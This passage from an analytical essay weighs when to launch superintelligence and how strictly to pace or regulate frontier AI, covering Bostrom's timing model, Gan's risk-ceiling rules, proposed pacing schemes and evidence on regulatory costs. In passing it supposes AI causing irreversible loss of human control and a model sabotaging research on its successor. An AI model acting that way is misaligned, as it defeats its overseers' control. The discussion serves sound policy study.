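Jones assumes that AI will arrive and calculates how much to spend on making it safer, while Bostrom's timing paper, the source of the advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause, calculates when it should arrive. Bostrom considers only people who already exist and counts the years of life they would gain or lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, or 5 million a month, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

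He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 more years on average. With it, he supposes that everyone's death rate could stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises expected lifespan when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *p* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

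In practice people could also launch later, after more safety work. Waiting another month makes sense as long as

**fall in AI risk × years gained > chance of dying that month × chance of a safe launch × years gained**

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth of its current level each year. Another month of work then lowers the risk by about 0.44 percentage points, which adds 6.1 expected years of life per person. But about one person in 480 dies during that month and misses a launch that had an even chance of going well, which loses 1.5 expected years per person. Waiting is therefore better at first. By the time the risk has fallen to 10%, another month gains 1.2 years and loses 2.6, so the launch should already have happened. The gain and loss are equal when the risk is about 19%, which takes 9.4 years to reach.

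Bostrom's results for this simple model include the following delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
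| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, while moderate progress favours the longest delays. When progress is very fast, a year or two of delay is enough, and when it is very slow, people die waiting while safety barely improves.

Discounting future years usually lengthens the best wait before launching superintelligence, because centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. With a 50% starting risk and safety progress of 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. But if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today, the best choice returns to launching now, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

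The advice to hurry and then pause comes from a more elaborate version of Bostrom's model, in which researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He assumes that risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. If AGI were available today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If it were due in five years and people could bring it forward, the best plan would be to build it at once and still pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. These answers depend heavily on the assumed schedule. The two most common pauses in his results, 0.3 years and 1.3 years, end exactly when he assumes progress slows.

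### What the life-years leave out

The calculation behind the 97% threshold shows only that expected lifespan would rise, though some readers took it as a claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. Most people don't simply try to maximise their expected lifespan. Bostrom points out that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot, and he allows for this by giving each extra year of life less value than the last. This lengthens the best delay by less than the coin toss might suggest, from 6.7 to 8.4 years, assuming a 50% risk, progress of 10% a year, later life that is twice as good and a 3% discount rate.

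The assumed 1,400 years of life matter more. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead, then for a 20% risk and progress of 10% a year, the best delay in the simple model would be nearly 11 years rather than eight months. Readers who doubt that superintelligence would soon end ageing therefore have little reason to rely on the short delays. Critics also pointed out that biotechnology might extend the lives of people now in their thirties and forties without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees in his paper that if this became likely, people would lose less by waiting and could wait longer.

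The average also obscures conflicts between people's interests. An 80-year-old with cancer has much more to gain from a quick launch than a healthy child, but may still care more about the grandchildren than about living for centuries. In an exchange about the paper, Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He also said he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse a view that considers only existing people.

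Counting everyone who might ever live changes the answer far more. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), a forerunner of Bostrom's paper, weighs the risk of launching AGI against other threats to humanity. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. The model implies that selfish people should accept an even higher risk, because an individual is far more likely to die in any given year than humanity is. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which are 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. If these were the only other dangers, and all that mattered was whether humanity survived, the best delay for a 20% AI risk that falls by a tenth each year would be about 40 years, compared with eight months under Bostrom's assumptions.

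People also disagree about whether a pause harms the patients who die during it. One side says a government that forbids life-saving research harms the patients who die waiting, much as it would by holding back a surgeon. The other side says the disease kills them, and failing to speed up a cure isn't the same as injuring someone. A cost-benefit calculation counts the deaths either way, but the distinction matters to people who think governments need a stronger reason to inflict harm than to withhold help.

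### Danger from time and danger from progress

In Bostrom's simple model, all the danger of AI comes from a single launch. The model leaves out state risk, which builds up for as long as a technology exists. For example, every year with nuclear weapons brings another chance of nuclear war. Transition risk comes from taking a new step, such as running a kind of system that nobody has run before, and it ends once the technology is established.

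Suppose that humanity must develop ten new technologies before it reaches safety. Developing each one carries a 1% transition risk, and every year until all ten are finished carries a 1% state risk. At one technology a year, each type of risk adds up to roughly 10 percentage points, for a total of about 20. At one every two years, the transition risk is still about 10 points but the state risk rises to about 20, so slowing down increases the total to about 30.

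Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a rate of technological growth above zero, and that this rate may easily be high. Growth can produce safer technology, and it also makes people richer and so willing to give up more for safety. Slowing growth below that rate leaves people both poorer and less safe, so a regulation that did this would go too far however highly someone valued safety.

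Slowing down can still reduce risk. A permanent halt avoids the transition risk of every technology that people never build. A temporary halt only postpones that risk, unless moving faster makes each step more dangerous. If developers double their pace and the danger per year also doubles, the total danger is unchanged, because the work takes half as long. If the danger per year quadruples, the total doubles. In a passage quoted in the commentary *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth raises transition risk in the second case, but add that the safest rate of growth is still above zero if there is any state risk.

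Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about the speed of technology as a whole, though. An earlier version, from December 2024, specified an acceleration that favours no sector. A rule that slows frontier AI but not vaccine research isn't the general slowdown they analyse. A rule can also move resources from making AI more capable to making it safer. The extra time then prolongs the danger but also lets researchers make later steps safer.

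### Four ways to pace the frontier

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, after AI employees called for pacing in an open letter. The group tentatively proposes four ways to slow development in the United States.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, in which companies may use all their computing power to serve customers but none to improve models. It needs little preparation, and the group sees it as a stopgap. Companies could still stockpile training data, and human researchers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

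The group next proposes that companies reserve minimum shares of their computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that also makes models more capable, companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. If a company used that share to improve its models, its rivals could copy the progress. The drawback is that fixed shares would gain most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas the group thinks extra time is most valuable late in development, when models are more capable.

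Another possibility is to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This has the most effect if AI starts to improve itself quickly and little otherwise, so sceptics might accept it. It also delays when a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor. The group recommends either this or the minimum shares, but not both.

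The last proposal is a cap on risk itself. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below, say, 1% a month. A company could then advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to choose safer but less efficient methods. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best system if governments ran it well. But the estimates would be subjective, companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

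The cap is also loose by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 30 months would together have about a 59% chance of causing a catastrophe. The group chose the number to show what the United States might achieve without losing its lead, not because it considers the risk tolerable.

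### A risk ceiling with a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a government could hold the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling while delaying AI by no more than a rival's lead allows. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control. The model covers takeoff, which the AI Futures Project defines as the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task.

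During takeoff, a company divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe that hasn't yet happened, is

**hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × share of danger that safety research has not removed**

Running a model creates state risk, and advancing creates transition risk. Safety research reduces both, and the knowledge it produces keeps protecting later models. Nobody knows how productive it is. The government has to write its rule before finding out, so Gan looks for the lowest productivity at which a rule still keeps both promises. (Other economists have studied speed limits that adapt as evidence arrives.)

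The numbers in Gan's scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not estimates from data. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A good system of risk caps would lower that chance to about 40%. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows 12 months of delay. To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan further assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the 40% outcome. This implies that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

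Three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months of takeoff. Without any safety research, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the normal 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would be too short, and no rule could meet both the risk ceiling and the delay limit.

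Gan then describes a rule that can keep them. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can match its original pace of capability research with an eighth of the total instead of half. It puts the rest into safety research. This learn-first rule works as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the scenario. At that lower bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% at full speed. If anything, this understates the benefit, because the 75% is based on more productive safety research than the 8%.

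Customers get no service for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. The percentage is low because services at full speed would be worth far more in the later years. Gan doesn't model whether a company could survive two and a half years without customers, or whether voters would accept the wait. With better evidence, the company could keep the same promise with a much smaller loss to customers. If the government could rule out any productivity below the scenario's own value, the company could learn for 7.5 months and then resume serving customers, who would lose only 4.1% of the value of five years of services. The risk would still be 8%.

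Almost anyone who accepts the 75% risk estimate would say that reducing it to 8% is worth losing 13% of five years' services. Gan does not convert the two figures to a common unit, and notes that other people's risk estimates are much lower. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers, for instance, are 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 5% and everything else stayed in proportion, the same rule would reduce it to about 0.3%. People would then give up the same services for a cut of less than 5 percentage points instead of 67, which might still be worthwhile, but less obviously so.

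If safety research achieved nothing, some of the pacing rules would do harm. In Gan's scenario, minimum computing shares would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer with dangerous models without learning from them. Restricting AI research to older models would raise the chance by 16.8 points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the same effect.

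Gan and Bostrom differ on when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the beginning, when the current model isn't very dangerous and new knowledge can make everything that follows safer. Bostrom would rather reach AGI quickly and study the real system. Gan also tests a scenario closer to Bostrom's view, where safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful. The best time to start is then just after month nine, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of what researchers learn from today's models will still apply to stronger ones, which they can study.

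Some extra safety doesn't require delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), models moving computing power from customers to safety research without taking any from capability research. In the model, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, and every new capability arrives on time. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is 25%.

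### The assumptions that matter most

Gan models the rival as a fixed deadline, but real rivals respond to each other. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that choose between speed and safety. They find that in a large enough market, companies race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A lead therefore gives a country time for safety research, but its companies may not use it that way.

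The table below shows how much the answers change when one assumption is changed. The results for humanity's survival and for a six-month lead come from putting new inputs into the published formulas.

| Assumption | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 2% instead of 0.5% | Jones: the best budget rises from 8.3% to 23.2% of GDP |
| Starting risk | 50% instead of 5%, with safety work cutting it by 10% a year | Bostrom: wait 9.4 years instead of launching now |
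| Productivity of safety research | Risk falls by 10% a year instead of 1%, starting from 50% | Bostrom: wait 9.4 years instead of launching now |
| Productivity of safety research | Less than 0.57 times the scenario's value | Gan: no rule can keep both the ceiling and the deadline |
| Discounting | 3% a year instead of none, with a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year | Bostrom: wait 29 years instead of launching now |
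| Weight on future people | One future population the size of today's | Jones: the best budget rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP |
| Weight on future people | Only humanity's survival counts, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year | Bostrom's model: wait about 40 years instead of eight months |
| A rival's lead | 6 months instead of 12 | Gan: the minimum productivity for keeping both promises rises from 0.57 to 0.72 |

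## What harm does excessive safety regulation do, and how often has it happened?

Jones measures the harm from safety measures in lost consumption, and Bostrom measures it in lost years of life, but neither total shows how an AI rule would cause harm. A rule can do so in five main ways: it can make useful products more expensive or delay them, keep new companies out, push work towards more dangerous substitutes, tie safety staff to outdated requirements, or give officials powers that they later use for something else. Economists have measured how rules in other industries affected costs, new entry and substitution. The case that AI rules would distract safety staff or empower the wrong people depends more on history and hypothetical scenarios.

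### Paperwork and delay

Complying with a safety rule takes time. Lawyers work out what it requires, engineers run and document tests, and managers delay the product until the documents are ready. Users then get the product later or pay more for it, and a few products are no longer worth finishing.

The best-known cost estimates for the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, date from 2021, three years before the final text. The European Commission estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, estimated costs of up to €400,000 for a small company and €31 billion over five years for the European economy. Most of the difference for a single company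 is the cost of building a quality-management system from scratch, which only the higher figure includes. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had helped prepare the Commission's figures, replied that many companies already have such a system and that most AI products aren't high-risk.

Those estimates cover AI applications, not the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The policy analyst Will Rinehart estimated that complying with a reporting rule the US Commerce Department proposed for advanced AI in 2024 could take a company up to 1,140 hours. At $200 an hour, that comes to $228,000, which is less than 0.05% of yearly revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the level at which California's fuller duties begin.

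So paperwork costs a frontier developer very little. Delay can cost far more. If a developer expects a new model to earn $10 billion a year and an approval process holds it back for three months, the developer loses $2.5 billion in sales, about 11,000 times the reporting bill. (Its customers lose less than that if the previous model does nearly the same job.)

For longer delays, Barnett suggested a simpler calculation than Bostrom's model in a discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024). About 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic, so a one-year pause must lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, thought a year's pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett doubted this because he put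 the total risk at not much more than 10%. His calculation sets a high bar for pauses because it assumes that AI would end death almost at once. By the same arithmetic, a rule that delays everything by a week needs to remove only about 0.013 points of risk.

### Do predicted costs come true?

Researchers have occasionally compared forecasts of what a rule would cost with estimates made after it took effect. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for rules with both a regulator's cost forecast and a fairly detailed later estimate, usually by an independent analyst. They found 25, mostly US federal rules on pollution and workplace safety. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate fell within the forecast's own error range or within 25% of the forecast. Twelve forecasts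 were too high and six were too low. The journal version (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson 2000) covers 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the cost of 14 and underestimated the cost of three.

Estimates of what a regulation will cost can be too high because companies invent cheaper ways to comply once they have to. Early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits to emit a ton later sold for about $150. Companies also complain when a regulator's estimate is too low but have little reason to correct one that is too high.

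A rule can also cost less than forecast because it did less than expected. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to install a $200,000 filter and only 50 do. The total cost is half the forecast, but each filter still cost $200,000, and half the pollution is still there. Mistakes like this explain much of the overestimation that Harrington and colleagues found. Estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too high about as often as too low, at least for the two main federal agencies in the sample. When a rule costs less for this reason, its benefits were probably overestimated too.

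Regulators can overestimate costs more often than they underestimate them without being biased. If nine rules in ten cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million, the average is $100 million. A regulator who forecasts $100 million every time will be right on average but too high nine times out of ten.

The sample isn't random, since it contains only rules that somebody later studied. Regulators have no duty to check their own forecasts, and the results may embarrass them. Several rules the experts remembered as clear examples of a wrong forecast turned out to have no detailed later figures.

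These findings justify some scepticism about the larger estimates of AI compliance costs. They are no reason to worry less about delay, because Harrington and colleagues left out discouraged investment and slower innovation, which nobody could measure rule by rule. That omission matters for frontier AI, where innovation is most of what people stand to lose. Economy-wide models that try to include indirect effects put the long-run social cost of regulation 30–50% above direct spending, but Harrington and colleagues point out that no one has tested such models against real outcomes.

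### Companies that never start

A fixed compliance cost burdens a small company more than a large one. It can also keep new products from being launched. A developer launches a product when its expected revenue exceeds its cost, so a rule that raises the cost eliminates the least promising launches. Users would lose little if developers could predict which products would succeed, because the eliminated ones would have failed anyway, but if developers can't predict this, some of the eliminated products would have succeeded.

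Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, looked for such losses after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from 2016 to 2019. No complete catalogue existed, so they started with a partial list and added apps that Google suggested as similar until the list stopped growing. They treated an app as gone after the last quarter in which they saw it, and used its number of ratings as a rough measure of use.

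The number of available apps fell by almost a third during 2018, from 2.8 million. New launches fell by 47%. Launches of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so developers evidently couldn't predict which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the drop in launches would reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

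Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google, not the law, had removed most of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that every app would have to support a recent version of Android. It then deleted those that developers hadn't updated, the first such removal in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, much as it had before.

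This is a serious objection to the claim that the law eliminated a third of existing apps. The evidence for a fall in launches is stronger, because launches also dropped by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain, and the estimated loss to users is based on that fall. But the law applies to any company in the world that handles Europeans' data, so there were no unaffected apps to serve as a comparison. Launches had also begun to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers anticipated the law, but a maturing market could produce a similar decline. Their 32% estimate also leaves out the value of the extra privacy, so it wouldn't show that the law went too far even if it were exactly right.

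Little of this applies to the companies that build frontier models, because training one takes so much money that no developer would give up over a €400,000 bill. The result is more relevant to rules that cover the thousands of small companies that build products on top of the models, such as the EU's high-risk requirements.

Licensing is different because a developer that is refused permission can't pay to proceed anyway. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay of short cautionary tales, includes one in which Congress bans training models above a certain size without a licence. Developers who publish their models' weights can't meet the conditions, so everyone has to rent AI from a few giants, whose profits double. The three biggest soon make more than half of US manufactured goods and largely run the country. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) similarly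 argues for regulating high-risk applications instead of models, because open development lets more people find and counter threats, as it has in cybersecurity.

Both arguments treat concentrated power as the greater danger. Someone more worried about an irreversible release of dangerous weights can accept all their claims about concentration and still want the licence. The size threshold then matters a great deal, because one that covers only the few largest models leaves plenty of open ones in use, at least until ordinary models grow past it.

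### Driving people to something worse

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity. The country still needed electricity, so the effect on safety depended on what replaced the nuclear power.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, estimates the policy's effects using hourly data from power stations. As Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*, they trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then ran the model twice, once with the closures as they happened and once with the reactors still running, and took the difference as their estimate of the policy's effect.

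Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after Jarvis and colleagues allowed for faster investment in renewables. They estimated the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 draft of the paper gave a higher estimate of about $12 billion a year, with some 1,100 extra deaths annually. They also weighed the cost against the reduced risk of nuclear accidents, and concluded that the closures would seem worthwhile to policymakers only if they greatly overestimated that risk or the cost of an accident.

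That makes Germany a much better candidate for overshoot than the privacy law. But the benefit of the phase-out is uncertain because, as Deschenes acknowledges, the chance of a rare accident is hard to measure. The phase-out was popular, with 81% support in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people who remember the 1986 Chernobyl disaster can easily picture a nuclear accident, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

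After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan closed all its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated the effect on health by comparing regions where prices rose by different amounts. They found that higher prices led households to use less electricity and caused more deaths in very cold weather. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated about 1,280 such deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of the population, and concluded that higher prices had killed more people than the accident had.

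In both countries, scientists already knew how dangerous the substitutes were. Researchers have studied death rates from coal smoke and cold homes for decades. If strict AI rules push work to a rival developer or another country, nobody knows how much more dangerous that would be.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a similar scenario. After a frightening film, the United States shuts down its leading AI companies and forbids anyone to link more than a handful of advanced chips. Some researchers emigrate to India and Australia, which the United States is unwilling to pressure because it needs them against China. Between one and four years later, AI is as advanced as it was before the ban, but the work is spread over more countries, some of which care less about safety. American safety researchers have meanwhile been studying weak systems, and little of what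 they learned applies to the new ones. The writer expects something like this if fear drives policy, though not this exact course of events.

Regulation could make AI less safe by driving work abroad, but only if a rule is strict enough to close companies at home, foreign rivals can take over quickly, and the work ends up somewhere with a lower standard of care. A duty to report incidents wouldn't have this effect, since no company would leave the country to save $228,000, but a ban might. The very large data centres that frontier developers need can't be moved abroad, but researchers can leave and future investment can go elsewhere.

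A broader version of the same fear is that any safety rule hands the lead to a rival country. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that a race without safeguards endangers everyone in it. That is a good argument against the idea that a country makes itself safe by abolishing oversight. It doesn't settle what would happen if only one country banned frontier development, so Abiri and the writer of the cautionary tale could both be right.

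### Safety staff with the wrong job

Some critics expect safety rules to make AI companies less safe by taking up their safety teams' time. Legislators write requirements based on their current concerns, and the technology then changes faster than the law. Since a company can't release a model without meeting the requirements, managers have the safety team work on those first and study new dangers later.

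In another of the cautionary tales, an engineer called Alice has a new model that is slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. The regulator won't approve it until she fixes this. She thinks the flaw hardly matters and wants to keep studying the model's abilities, some of which nobody has fully explored. But she has already spent two months investigating them, and a colleague another month, without finding anything dangerous. Her manager tells her to work only on the approval or lose her job.

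There is no evidence yet from AI companies that their warnings about excessive regulation were right, but precaution has caused harm in public health. In 1976 the US government vaccinated tens of millions of people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the campaign caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks that may have been serious.

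Money helps AI developers less with this problem than with paperwork. A rich company can hire more lawyers to fill in forms, but few people can investigate an unfamiliar ability in a frontier model, and a company can't quickly train more. If a ten-person team has to put four people on an obsolete test, the company loses 40% of that work until it finds replacements. But a company under commercial pressure might have moved those four people to a product anyway. Alice's manager had been shielding her from an impatient boss for weeks before the regulator's demand determined what she would work on.

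The damage outdated requirements do depends on how they are written into law. A fixed list of tests becomes outdated quickly. Under California's act, each developer writes its own plan, so the safety team can propose a better test without waiting for the legislature. Similarly, Kokotajlo's minimum proposal would have developers tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals and limits. Outsiders could then see when the reasons were poor.

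### New powers in the wrong hands

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog *Maximum Progress*, accepts that AI could be extremely dangerous but thinks governments would make the danger worse. He argues that officials answer to voters at home and face another election within a few years, while most victims of a catastrophe would live abroad or in the future. Officials also gain from military strength and from doing favours for well-organised groups. He thinks campaigners who frighten the public about AI create support for new powers, which officials then use for their own purposes.

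Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies review the environmental effects of projects. The environmental movement helped to win the law around 1970, but it now has exemptions for oil, gas and highways and none for solar farms, wind farms or high-speed rail. In another example, governments held back civilian nuclear reactors while they raced each other to build bombs. Something similar began to happen with AI in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman AI may threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

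One of the cautionary tales describes a less sinister mechanism. A regulator rations computing power to reduce the risk of extinction, but it turns down a small group that wants to study how models work inside and approves giant AI companies and arms manufacturers. Nobody plans this outcome. It happens because the forms suit organisations that officials already know, and because the law came from a coalition whose members wanted incompatible things.

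Kokotajlo replied that advocates of regulation know all this. He argued that regulation often fails to work as intended, but that a world without any would be in even more danger. He wanted specific AI rules that would be hard to corrupt, and opposed a general increase in regulation. He worried that the largest companies would end up exempt from a pause meant mainly for them, and said this was part of why he had left OpenAI. Tabarrok answered that even a campaign for specific rules can backfire, as it did for environmentalists, who got the specific powers they asked for.

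The AI researcher Richard Ngo distrusts the argument that a bad remedy is worth trying when the alternative looks even worse. He thinks rules strict enough to satisfy someone who puts the risk of catastrophe above 80% might lead to a totalitarian state, or put AI under officials who are worse than the companies at making it behave as intended. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may therefore have good reason to oppose such rules. Kokotajlo answered that the same objection would rule out surgery on a patient who is likely to die without it. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, thinks advanced AI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and supports a pause partly to gain time to prevent that.

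Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone should trust companies focused on the next quarter's profits over governments focused on the next election. Tabarrok replied that owners have a reason to look further ahead. A farmer about to retire doesn't ruin the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This incentive works for harm that lowers the asset's price, but it works badly for a catastrophe, because a company's shares can't fall below zero however many people the company kills.

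Tabarrok's examples show that regulatory powers can drift from their original purpose, but not how often they do, because he chose cases where it had happened. They also concern permits more than disclosure. A government that can refuse permits can use them to favour its friends, while a duty to publish a safety plan gives officials much less opportunity to do so. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) describes writers who agree that AI could kill millions and that narrow rules against this are needed, yet keep opposing the narrow bills that legislators actually propose. This pattern should worry people on Tabarrok's side, because any bill could drift in principle, so that possibility can't be enough to reject one.

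Of the five routes, this one probably applies best to a few very rich AI developers. They are a small, well-organised group that gains from bending a rule, and armies are interested in their products. It is also the only route that nobody has quantified.

### How often the alarm was false

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked claims that environmental and health rules were unnecessary. They searched for such claims and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases in which somebody had called a rule unnecessary, most of them in a few books by critics of regulation.

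Hansen and Tickner report only four genuine false alarms, meaning cases in which a regulator acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave scientists high confidence (at least 67%) that the activity didn't pose that risk. The four were the 1976 swine flu campaign and measures against the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

Hansen and Tickner judged the risk to be real in about a third of the 88 cases. In another third, including long-term use of mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. Some of the remaining alarms, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, never led to regulation. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced, and that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments ignored.

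Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that they had labelled many uncertain risks as real. In some cases they had treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measurement, and in others they had taken a statistical association for a proven cause. Cox argued that such standards would hide false alarms even if there were many.

Another difficulty is that a rule can go much too far against a real danger, and Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm excludes such cases. Critics had said that acid rain did little or no harm in America, but Hansen and Tickner classed the risk as real because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests. That damage refutes the critics' claim, but it doesn't show that every limit on emissions was worth its cost. Germany's reactor closures would not count as a false alarm either, since reactors can melt down.

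Four out of 88 also doesn't mean that regulators go wrong 5% of the time. The 88 cases are accusations rather than a sample of rules, and some involve no rule. The ignored warnings aren't a representative sample either. Hansen and Tickner's chapter appears in a European report series whose editors chose most of the case studies because they were ignored warnings.

AI rules would almost never count as false alarms under this definition, because scientists would have to become confident that a regulated model had never posed the danger the regulator feared. That is hard even for chemicals. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. To find out how often safety rules go too far, someone would have to take a random sample of rules and compare what the last steps of each one cost with what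 they prevented.

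## Which tests show that one more rule costs more than it is worth?

Surveying past rules would take years, but regulators can already test a single rule before they adopt it. Each test compares the rule's cost with the harm it would prevent. Usually nobody knows how much harm that is, so the tests differ mainly in how they deal with the missing figure and in which side loses the argument if it stays unknown.

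### Working backwards from the cost

US federal agencies have to analyse the costs and benefits of their larger rules, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them how. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced guidance from 2003, but the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025 and restored the earlier version. While the 2023 text applied, agencies had to do this analysis for rules expected to affect the economy by at least $200 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*.

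Sometimes an agency can't put a figure on a rule's main benefit. The 2003 guidance then tells it to work out how small that benefit could be before the rule stopped paying for itself. This is break-even analysis, and for a rule against a single kind of disaster it comes to

**break-even cut in yearly risk = yearly cost ÷ loss if the disaster happens**

Someone still has to judge whether the rule would really cut the risk by that much.

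In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied this method to American counterterrorism. They calculated that yearly domestic spending rose by about $75 billion after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public already removed 45% of the risk, and they generously credited the new spending with removing another 50%. They then calculated how many attacks a year would have to occur in a country with no security at all for the increase to break even.

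| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
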